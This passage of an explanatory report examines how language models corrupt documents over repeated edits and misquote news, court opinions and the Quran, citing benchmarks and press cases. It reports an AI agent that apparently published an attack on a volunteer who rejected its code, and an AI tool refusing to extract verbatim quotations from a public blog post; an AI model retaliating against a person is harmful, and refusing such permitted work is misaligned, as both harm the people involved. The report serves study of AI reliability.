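The average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python was the exception, since 17 models returned the code almost intact. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds.

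These scores are weighted, so they are not percentages of correct words. A few wrong quantities can lower a recipe's score by many points even if nearly all of its words are unchanged. When Laban and colleagues write that the three leading models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content", 25 is the average drop in the weighted score.

Errors build up because each session's output is the next session's source. If the model changes an amount in the ledger, it has no earlier version to check against in the next session and will preserve the wrong amount. At a constant rate of loss, Gemini would have kept 0.968<sup>10</sup>, or about 72%, of its score. It kept 80.9%, and the other models in the table also kept more than a constant rate would predict.

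One likely reason is that the losses were concentrated in some of the documents. Suppose that one document in ten loses 32% of its remaining score in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average after one round trip is again 96.8, but after ten it is about 90, because the damaged documents' scores are already close to zero. In the actual results, drops of at least ten points in a single round trip made up 86% of Gemini's total loss, but 62% of its runs had none.

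The main results may also understate the losses for a user who asks for something new each time, because the tasks repeat. When Laban and colleagues used the same edit in all ten round trips, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1, compared with 66.9 for a mixture of edits. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text can fall into a cycle when a model repeatedly paraphrases or translates it, and something similar may happen here. Even with repeated tasks, the losses continued, and GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100 interactions.

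A short test can miss much of this. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten. The effect of a document's length also grew with more round trips. In a separate test of GPT 5.4 on five kinds of document, versions of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after one round trip and versions of about 10,000 tokens scored 90.1. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Removing the unneeded files from the main test raised GPT 5.4's first score by 0.4 points and its final score by 6.3.

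Weak models mostly lost content. Missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, compared with 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' damage came from items that were present but wrong. A user is much more likely to miss a wrong amount in a ledger than a missing entry, which makes the ledger shorter.

In an analysis of GPT 5.2, documents with many repeated phrases survived editing slightly better than ordinary prose, although Wen and colleagues found that models lose their place in repetitive text. The repeated phrases in a chemical record or a table are often field names, and the model can still use the values between them to keep its place. The long strings that Wen and colleagues used had far fewer such markers.

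### Naming the change instead of retyping the file

A model does not have to write out a file to change it. Suppose a user wants to lower the adult dose in the Corvexin leaflet from 10 mg to 5 mg, and the dose is on line 14 of 60. The model could make the change in any of these ways:

| Method | What the model writes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | The whole leaflet | Any line can change |
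| Search and replace | Old text: "Adults take 10 mg"; new text: "Adults take 5 mg" | The old text is missing or occurs more than once |
| Patch with line numbers | A new version of line 14 | The line number is wrong |
| Line ranges | Keep lines 1–13, insert the new line, keep lines 15–60 | A range starts or ends in the wrong place |
| Code | A short program that makes the change | The program changes too much or too little |

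Software can carry over the rest of the leaflet unchanged in every method except the full rewrite. Search and replace still requires the model to copy a few words exactly, but a mistake there usually stops the edit, whereas a copying error in a full rewrite produces no such warning. *AT-AT* (2026) reprints the instructions for a search-and-replace tool in OpenCode, a coding agent. The tool returns an error if it cannot find the old text or finds it more than once, and the model can then try again with a longer excerpt.

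Models have trouble with line numbers. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to edit code in several formats and measured how often its first attempt worked.

| What the model writes | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1 |
| A patch with line numbers | 14.1–37.7 |
| A patch that quotes the surrounding text | 45.7–54.4 |
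| New versions of the affected functions | 57.3 |

The ranges cover different versions of the same format. Replacing whole functions worked as well as rewriting the program, probably because a function is a natural unit of code, while a patch can be a set of disconnected lines. When Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to choose the shorter of the two formats, it was just as accurate and cut time and cost by over 30% on long programs. A targeted edit is not necessarily more accurate than a rewrite, at least for a small model.

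The same may be true of stronger models. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a study of configuration files, reports that leading models usually rewrite a file faithfully, but that patches are unreliable for models of every strength. One problem is that some software accepts a patch when the surrounding text matches only roughly, so if two parts of a file contain the same setting, a correct change can end up in the wrong part. The study's alternative is to have the model name a setting and its new value, and let software find the line.

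Choosing what to keep also requires precision. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) studied 482 edits of documents and code with known correct results. Depending on the data set, 74% to 98% of the correct result was lines that software could copy from the original. With the right line ranges, software rebuilt all 482 results exactly. When Liu randomly shifted the ends of the ranges by up to one line, only 15% were correct. Even with the correct edits, search and replace reproduced only 81% to 94% of the results, because the text to replace sometimes occurred more than once.

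### Why tools did not help in DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. The models scored about six points lower on average with these tools than without them. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

This result is weak evidence about targeted edits, because the models had no search-and-replace tool. The writing tool replaced the whole file with text the model had typed, so a model that used it still regenerated the document. GPT 5.4 used only that tool for 49% of its edits and only code for 45%. GPT 4.1, which used code much less, lost nine points with tools. The tools also made the models process two to five times as much input, which may have caused further errors.

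Code could in principle protect much of the ledger from copying errors. The model would choose a category for each payment, and a program would move the original lines into the matching files, much as software inserts the quotations in Anthropic's Citations feature. But the model could still choose the wrong category, and software can copy less when the task also involves rewording or converting the entries.

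### What the benchmark leaves open

The tasks change a document more than most everyday edits do. Laban and colleagues chose tasks that transform the whole file and excluded those that a short program could easily complete. Correcting a date changes almost nothing, and people rarely split a ledger and merge it again five times. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well models reorganise a document than of how well they correct one.

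Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and its set of tools as simplified. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

The method can also give a high score to an incomplete edit, because a model that does only part of the edit has less to undo. GPT 5.4 reviewed 12,409 steps and judged that the model had only partly attempted the instruction in 16.7% of them.

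Stronger models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test. Progress was fast even among the models tested. GPT 4o finished at 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, finished at 71.5. The exact scores are now a poor guide to what the best models can do, but newer systems still make changes that nobody requested.

### Small edits in newer systems

In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three office assistants in September 2026 on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. One of them, OpenAI's Codex running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made every requested change on 50 simple tasks but passed the full check on only 42. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. This fault is much smaller than the damage in DELEGATE-52, but it could matter if the sheet contained salaries.

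None of the three systems passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which required consistent changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Codex averaged 80 out of 100 for leaving other content alone but only 44 for making the required changes, so unwanted edits were not its main problem. The checks were strict and may have rejected acceptable alternatives, and nobody reviewed the results by hand.

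Another assistant, WorkBuddy, correctly moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but it changed the obligation by leaving out the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. In a spreadsheet, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the current value, so the number was right but would no longer change with the data.

Software can reject some of these edits before saving them. In *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the user's request into a set of limits that software enforces. If the user asks to change a paper's title, the limits allow changes to two lines of one file and list text that must stay, such as the author's name. The software also checks that the file has not changed since the model read it, so that saving an old copy doesn't erase a co-author's work.

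Chen and colleagues tested this with three small models and deliberately added faults to the edits or files. With ordinary patches, 252 faults got through in 360 runs, and the models completed 29% of the tasks safely. With the limits, none got through in 360 runs, and the models completed 87% of the tasks. Rewriting the whole file also let none through, but succeeded in only 8 of 179 runs. The comparison favours the limits, because the tasks tested the kinds of rule that the limits enforce. Chen and colleagues also treat the results as descriptive, because the system failed to set up valid limits in one run.

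These limits don't ensure that the new text is right, and if they are too tight, they can block necessary changes. Suppose another page of the Corvexin leaflet says that kidney patients take half the adult dose. Lowering the adult dose from 10 mg to 5 mg makes that sentence wrong, because the dose for kidney patients is still 5 mg. A search for "10 mg" would not find that sentence. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models update such dependent statements after a fact changes in a scientific manuscript. Even the best system missed about 30% of the hard cases, where the dependent statement did not repeat the changed fact directly.

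## Quotations in news answers and in journalism

When a model helps edit a news article, it should above all leave the text inside quotation marks unchanged. Readers take the marks to mean that a particular person used exactly those words, and a journalist who gets them wrong can mislead readers and face legal trouble. Two studies by broadcasters in 2025 found serious faults in about one in eight of the AI answers that quoted someone. In 2026, false quotations from AI tools appeared in a book about truth, on a technology news site and in several Irish newspapers.

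### How often assistants misquote the news

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists reviewed the answers. It published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. Sixty-two answers quoted BBC articles. In eight of those answers, or 13%, the quotation was altered or did not appear in the article.

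With only eight cases in 62 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%, even if the answers were a random sample. Each assistant gave fewer than 16 of these answers on average, which is too few to tell which one quoted best.

The BBC then repeated the test on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and the prompts told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists checked 2,709 answers to these questions and found that 45% had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. The most common was poor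 sourcing, in 31% of the answers.

Of these answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with it. Gemini did worst, at 20% of 290 answers, and Copilot did best, at 4% of 190. The combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity, calculated from the totals, was roughly 10%. Copilot also quoted least often, in 28% of its answers, compared with 46% for Perplexity.

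Some of Gemini's errors may come from bad links rather than bad copying. The journalists compared each quotation with the source the assistant had cited, and Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it quoted a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*. A genuine quotation with the wrong link would fail the comparison. (This one was not quite genuine either, since Gemini had added words to it, and the programme was satire.)

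The 12% is a share of answers, so it does not give the chance that any one quotation is wrong. A Perplexity answer with three false quotations counts once, and so does an answer with one false quotation among several accurate ones. The 13% covers only quotations from BBC articles, while the 12% covers answers collected by all 22 broadcasters, so their similarity does not show that assistants had stopped improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

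The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they use it to call for regulation and more control over their content. The models are also old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the strongest models now copy short quotations almost perfectly when told to quote exactly. But people asking about the news rarely ask for exact wording, and a recent assistant might still tidy up a politician's sentence, as GPT-5.4 did with parents' words in education plans.

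### Fabricated and altered quotations

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, sorts the faults into four kinds. The table's last column indicates whether software would detect the fault by searching the cited page for the text in quotation marks.

| Fault | Example | Caught by a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: the words are completely invented | Perplexity attributed a statement about a refuse workers' strike to Birmingham City Council, and the BBC could not find it anywhere | Yes |
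| Altered: the words only partly match the original | Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" | Yes |
| Wrong or misleading speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the words were those of a Ukrainian minister | No, because the words match |
| Not marked as a quotation | Perplexity left out the quotation marks that would have separated copied text from paraphrase | No, because there is nothing marked to search for |

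An altered quotation can be nearly harmless or badly wrong. The union leader said that members could not afford pay cuts of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation", which Perplexity misquoted as "without any compensation". This would have been a fair paraphrase without the quotation marks, though mitigation could also mean something other than money, such as phasing in the cuts.

Another Perplexity answer, about Türkiye, would have misrepresented its source even without the quotation marks. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet", which is a claim about Türkiye's progress rather than about whether the criteria can change. It also did not name the Parliament as the speaker.

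AI models can also present a reporter's words as a quotation from someone else. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." A journalist at the broadcaster Radio-Canada suspected that ChatGPT had picked the phrase up from news reports that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war, in which only the word "stupid" was his.

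A program that checks quotations could miss this last error. Such programs often ignore punctuation, so that curly and straight quotation marks count as the same. If the program also ignores the marks around "stupid" in the news report, it will find "stupid trade war" there and accept the quotation. To catch the error, it would have to compare the words with Trudeau's speech or track where each quotation in the report starts and ends.

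An assistant can also mislead readers by dropping a quotation. In an answer to a Czech broadcaster, Copilot presented as fact the claim that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The claim was an opinion from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. An attributed paraphrase would have been enough, because readers needed to know whose view it was more than they needed his exact words.

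### How false quotations reached print

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent then apparently published an attack on him. Several sentences that the article attributed to Shambaugh's blog were not there. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reprints one of them, in which he supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace.

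Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* includes a statement from Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors. Edwards says he asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract verbatim passages from the blog post for his outline. The tool refused, which he thought was because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words.

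Edwards was ill with Covid and in a hurry, and he did not check the quotations in his notes against the blog. His co-author trusted him to have quoted accurately. Ars Technica already banned AI-generated text unless it was labelled and included for demonstration, but the article still went out. The site withdrew it and, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, later dismissed Edwards.

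PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh had a different theory. His blog blocks AI tools, so he guessed that the tool could not read the page and made something up. Edwards's version is better evidence because he was the one using the tools, although he was also explaining his own mistake. If he is right, the correct words were in ChatGPT's input when the failure happened.

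In March 2026, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor, had published dozens of false quotations in his newsletter. Vandermeersch had also run the Irish arm of NRC's owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's fellow in journalism and society. The AI-generated quotations began with summaries. They appeared in 15 of 53 pieces, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). Some were missing from the articles and studies he had named as sources, and seven of the people quoted said they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended him and removed eight of his articles from the Irish Independent's website, according to The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026).

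In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries without checking them. He wrote that he had put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases", but he also blamed language models for producing "irresistible quotes". The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) noted that this leaves unclear who created the quotations. The tools may have presented invented words as direct speech, or Vandermeersch may have added the quotation marks to their summaries himself, which a model that copied perfectly would not have prevented.

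Vandermeersch had realised months earlier that some of the quotations were wrong, but he did not correct them before NRC exposed them. The Irish Times found no explanation for why he had not warned the Irish newspapers that reprinted the pieces, whose editors had reported to him until recently.

The third case involved far more editing. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. Days later, The New York Times reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed. The Miami Herald also ran the story, as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum at first admitted to "a handful". In October, he put the number at 26, in a book with more than 400 citations, in *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

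Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He writes that during the editing it "fixed" some quotations in an attempt to improve them. This is plausible, since a model that retypes a chapter to refine its language may smooth out an awkward quotation just as it would one of the author's own sentences.

The explanation fits the most prominent example less well. The book quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that an advanced language model "is like a mirror", followed by two sentences on the emptiness behind it. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reports that Swisher told The New York Times she "never said that". A tool can only polish a quotation that exists, so either it changed a real remark beyond recognition or the quotation was invented earlier, perhaps in a summary.

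The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says he and his editors caught the obvious faults, such as dead links, invented references and quotations with no source, but some errors survived because they read well. Proofreaders who look for awkward sentences can miss fabricated quotations, which are seldom awkward. The October essay includes a quotation from ChatGPT, which Rosenbaum had asked to clarify its maker's position on truth. Even if he copied the reply exactly, a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of a company's policy.

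### What a paraphrase would have cost

Edwards could have printed ChatGPT's version as a paraphrase, without quotation marks, if it reflected the blog post accurately. Readers would have missed only Shambaugh's own phrasing. But the exact words were just as easy to get, because the post was public and only a couple of pages long, and Edwards had already copied it to paste into ChatGPT.

Vandermeersch thought that he too should have paraphrased. Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, disagreed. He had quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". In *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an essay in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Bell replied that nobody could have paraphrased these words, because she had never said them. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations to eight people from a CJR project on the future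 of journalism, and none of the quotations came from it.

Bell's argument is stronger in the case of her own quotation. A sentence such as "Bell believes that journalism needs deeper understanding more than new technology" would still have credited her with a view she had not expressed, and it would have been much harder to disprove. NRC's investigation began when a journalist could not verify certain quotations. A vague paraphrase gives a suspicious reader no exact words to look for, so Vandermeersch might have escaped notice for longer if he had paraphrased, as he advised.

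Similarly, a paraphrase would have attributed the mirror comparison to Swisher just as wrongly. Rosenbaum could have made the comparison himself, since it didn't depend on anything only Swisher knew, and he would have lost only the authority of her name.

A writer who has put quotation marks around a loose but accurate summary should remove them. If the writer does not know whether the person said anything like it, the writer has to remove the attribution too.

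### What a text search would have caught

A plain search of Shambaugh's blog for a few words of each false quotation in the Ars Technica article would have found no match. Software could run this search for every quotation before publication. With a looser search, it could also show the most similar sentence in the source, so that an editor can tell an altered quotation from an invented one. The union leader's altered statement still contained "of up to £8,000", which would be enough to find the original.

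The same check would have worked on any report Vandermeersch summarised, because he must have had the text to give to the AI tool. But he published his newsletter in Dutch and English, and a translated quotation cannot match its original word for word. A program would have to check the original wording first, and then a person or a model would have to compare the translation with it. The EBU study had this difficulty too, since 18 of its 22 broadcasters worked in languages other than English.

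Rosenbaum's book would have been the hardest to check. A program would have needed the text of every article and book he quoted and a transcript of every interview. The first quotation that The New York Times asked about came from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A program has nothing to search when a quotation has neither a named speaker nor a document. Still, a program could have done most of the checking if Rosenbaum had saved each source when he first quoted from it.

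Searching the web is a poor way to check a quotation. A quotation that appears nowhere online may come from a talk that nobody transcribed. Bell spent some time looking for where she might have said the words about immersive understanding, and Google's AI summary pointed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. Once a false quotation is published, a search can seem to confirm it by finding the article that contains the error. Bell warned that such quotations are often impossible to remove from the internet.

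Asking the speaker can settle cases that a search cannot, and Rosenbaum did this with Swisher for the new edition. But asking takes time, and a recording or the original text is better evidence because people don't always remember their exact words.

All three writers knew that AI tools invent things. Edwards was Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, Vandermeersch had warned colleagues about this very mistake, and Rosenbaum was writing a book on the subject. Lawyers have also submitted invented quotations from judgments to courts, despite repeated warnings. An automatic check of every quotation would help more than another reminder to be careful, because it would not depend on a tired writer remembering to do it.

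## Quotations from court opinions and from the Quran

A quotation in a news article is evidence of what someone said, but the exact words of a court opinion or a scripture also have authority. US appeal courts, for example, overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous", and a brief that quoted this as "plainly mistaken" would seem to describe a different test. Muslims regard the Arabic text of the Quran as the word of God, so a writer may not change its wording to make it read better. In both fields, a close paraphrase inside quotation marks is an error even when it keeps the meaning.

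Unlike most interviews, court opinions and scriptures also have official texts, so software can check a quotation against them. But a match doesn't show that the words come from the cited place or that the writer has understood them.

### Deleting the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, is a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not checked the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

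Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote in a letter to both sides dated 1 July that Rollo had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". (Fiduciaries are people, such as company directors, who must act in someone else's interest.) Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about using a company's money for personal benefit.

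The correction withdrew the claim that a court had used particular words but kept the claim that the court had adopted the principle. The brief still failed to support that second claim.

Deleting the quotation marks also made the error harder to find. In 2025 a litigant before the same judge had quoted a real case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, as holding that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." (Discovery is the exchange of evidence before a trial.) The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) could not find that sentence in *Deutsch* or in any other case. Without quotation marks, someone has to read the case to discover a false claim like the one about *Perconti*. Rollo correctly insisted that his authorities were real, but he also insisted that they supported his arguments.

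The court sanctioned Rollo in November. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court faulted him for not verifying the brief and did not penalise the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) says that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

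### Can an AI agent check the citations?

In the Princeton University study *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI could catch such errors. Their data set, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short passages. 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are AI models' statements of what a court decided, and most are wrong. The passages contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

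The researchers created misquotes by having a model replace one or two words of a genuine quotation with synonyms. For example, a dispute that "specifically falls within those carve-outs" became one that "specifically resides within those exclusions". Deleting the quotation marks would repair this sentence, unlike the one in *Leiske*, because the synonyms kept its meaning. To misrepresent a case, the researchers changed the meaning of the rule that the brief attributed to it.

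The main system was an agent that could take up to 30 steps per passage. It could search the web, look up citations in the free court-opinion database CourtListener, and search inside the opinions it found. The researchers ran this agent with five models and also tested Claude Code, which has its own software for using tools. The table shows four of the six systems.

| Faulty citations caught (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B |
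|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 58.1 |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 49.1 |
| Words misquoted | 95.2 | 78.6 | 71.7 | 31.0 |
| Content misrepresented | 83.2 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| Wrong page | 52.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 | 18.9 |

The team's earlier blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reported a lower figure for GPT-5 on misquotes (82.6%) and almost the same figure on misrepresented content (84.0%). The difference on misquotes amounts to only about six quotations, because the researchers tested the models on 30% of the data set, which would include about 50 misquotes.

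All six systems still caught a smaller share of misquotes than of non-existent cases. A single database lookup can show that a cited case does not exist, but to catch a misquote, an agent has to find the right opinion, get its full text and search it for the quoted words. About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

A quotation can still read normally after a synonym replaces one of its words, so only a comparison with the original reveals the change. GPT-5 spent 37% of its steps searching inside opinions it had already retrieved, while Qwen3-8B spent 15%, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

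Some differences between a quotation and its source are legitimate. Lawyers put a changed letter in brackets, as in "[T]he", and one brief contained "fact checking", which could also be spelled "factchecking". A program that requires identical characters will flag such cases, but one that is too loose may miss a changed word. Liu and colleagues treated some of these differences as optional and did not penalize a model for flagging or ignoring them.

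The agent also compared the wording clumsily. In 8.2% of its runs, GPT-5 found a passage in an opinion and then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the new search found nothing, the agent sometimes lowered its confidence in a quotation it had already confirmed. It would make more sense to have the model find the opinion and ordinary software compare the words.

GPT-5 raised many false alarms too. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were faulty, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code, which missed more errors. Gaps in CourtListener caused some of these false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them, while Gemini flagged two thirds.

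Some of the alarms were justified, because the original briefs contained more than ten mistakes. One quotation, for example, had "jurisdiction over all" civil proceedings where the source had "jurisdiction of all". Even careful lawyers misquoted sources long before they had AI. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably search more thoroughly, but they still can't check opinions they don't have access to.

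### How often models get verses wrong

Writers cite the Quran by chapter and verse, so 2:256 is verse 256 of chapter 2. Hadith are reports of what Muhammad said and did, and Muslims cite them from collections such as al-Bukhari's. Models misquote both, but it is hard to say how often, because researchers tend to count misquotations together with other errors.

Bouchekif and colleagues saw some models, especially open-source ones, make up Quranic verses to justify answers about inheritance law (cited in Ziani, 2026, *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*).

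Ziani's own study used 600 Arabic questions about Islam from a competition in detecting errors in AI answers. The answers apparently came from Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, and 341 of them (57%) contained an error. That figure includes wrong names, dates and rulings, so the share with a misquoted verse must be lower. The competition's overview, *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), notes that an answer can be right on the main point and still have the wrong verse number, quotation or attribution.

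Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, asked GPT-4o, Fanar and Ansari AI for essays on 50 topics from Islamic blogs. Ansari AI is a chatbot that searches the Quran and hadith before it answers. Another OpenAI model, o3, looked up the references in all 150 essays and scored each from 1 to 5 for its use of sources. GPT-4o averaged 3.38, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82, so Ansari's search tools gave it no visible advantage over GPT-4o. Because the scores also reflect how well an essay uses its sources, they can't be converted into a rate of misquoted verses.

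Two broader studies found similar problems. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested models on Islamic law and found invented or false content in 19% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and in over 55% of the weakest models' answers. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), Akbar, Hussain and colleagues had people in Australia and the UK ask six AI systems everyday religious questions, and based their conclusions on the 25 questions with complete responses. All six systems had recurring problems with citations, including incomplete hadith references and unverifiable claims. Answers from the two countries usually agreed in meaning but often gave different references, so a reader who has checked the references in one answer can't assume that the same question will produce them again.

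### The right words from the wrong verse

The most useful evidence from Mushtaq and colleagues is the log of individual references that o3 checked. One essay quoted the well-known words "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited 2:62, but they are from 2:256. Verse 2:62 is about the reward that awaits believers, including Jews and Christians.

If a writer quotes words from the Quran but wrongly cites them as 2:62, a program that searches the whole text will find the words and accept the quotation, while one that checks only 2:62 will reject it as if it were invented. To describe the error correctly, software has to search the whole text and then compare where it found the words with the verse the writer cited.

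In the log, another essay cited 29:46 for "To you your religion, to me mine." o3 looked up 29:46, didn't find the phrase there, and recorded a misquotation. But the phrase is a familiar translation of 109:6, so only the verse number was wrong, as with 2:62. The distinction matters because an editor can correct a wrong number but has to delete an invented verse.

Lawyers have the same problem with page numbers. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 confirmed that two phrases were in a Supreme Court decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but could not confirm the cited pages because the stored text had no page markers. For many cases, only commercial databases provide these markers, which helps explain the low scores for wrong pages. Liu and colleagues cite a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations without page numbers.

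A model can quote a verse correctly but attribute it to the wrong speaker. One of Fanar's answers attributed the prayer in Quran 7:89 to the prophet Hud, but the speaker in that verse is the prophet Shu'ayb. Ziani had trained a model to detect errors, partly on 5,000 examples of verses and hadith with altered words, but it still accepted this answer. It classified 93.5% of the test answers correctly, though that score may be too high because its training data included 600 examples from the same collection as the test.

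### What a search of the official text can prove

The Quran's text is fixed, with a little over 6,200 verses. Software can therefore prove that an Arabic verse is invented by searching every recognised version, allowing for differences in spelling, and finding no trace of it. If a quotation is only slightly wrong, the software can supply the correct text. This makes the Quran ideal for systems that insert stored text instead of letting a model retype it.

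Researchers have worked on this in a competition called IslamicEval 2025, which its organisers describe as the first on models' hallucinations in Islamic content. One team, HUMAIN, entered a three-stage system to detect and correct errors in quotations from the Quran and hadith. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about Islam, cites both. Such a system must recognise which words in an answer are meant as scripture before it can check them. This can be difficult because people often work a few words of a verse into their own sentences.

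Databases of case law are much less complete. Courts publish new opinions every day, and no free US database has them all. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the 27,949 different citations in the briefs they had collected and found no match for about 10%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a case is invented, and models caused many of the false alarms by treating it as proof. A failed search is stronger evidence in Canada, where a free national database has nearly complete coverage since 2001.

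The log marks the two misnumbered Quran quotations as refuted, but it marks a claim about Muhammad only as unverified. The claim was that he would often start the day by reciting a particular invocation, and o3 found no such report in the major hadith collections. Those collections are large, and the same saying often survives in several wordings. Scholars also grade reports by how reliably people passed them on, so even an exact quotation may come from a report they reject.

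One hadith in the log was a paraphrase in quotation marks. The essay's version was advice to turn to God in prayer if you "are unable to make up your mind." In al-Bukhari's collection, anyone considering a task is told to offer a specific prayer of two units and then say certain words. The idea is marked in the log as a match, but the wording as inexact. Removing the quotation marks and adding the reference would have corrected this honestly, although a reader who wanted to perform the prayer would still need the original instructions.

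### Translations, readings and editions

Translation makes most of these comparisons harder. The essay that cited 2:62 used the word "compulsion", but the translation that o3 retrieved begins "There shall be no coercion in matters of faith". A program can check an English quotation word for word only against the translation the writer used. A safer method is to identify the Arabic verse and then insert a named translation from a stored copy.

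The Arabic text also has several accepted readings, which differ in some vowels and words. In the first chapter, most printed copies call God the "master" of the Day of Judgement, while others have "king". Scholars recognise both, so a checker that uses only one edition would wrongly mark the other reading as an error. Editions also number some verses differently, which could explain a citation that is off by one or two, but probably not one that is off by 194.

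Court opinions also come in different versions, since a court may correct an opinion after releasing it and publishers may number its pages differently. A good checker would record which version it used, so that a lawyer could tell a misquotation from a difference between editions.

### When the words match but the meaning does not

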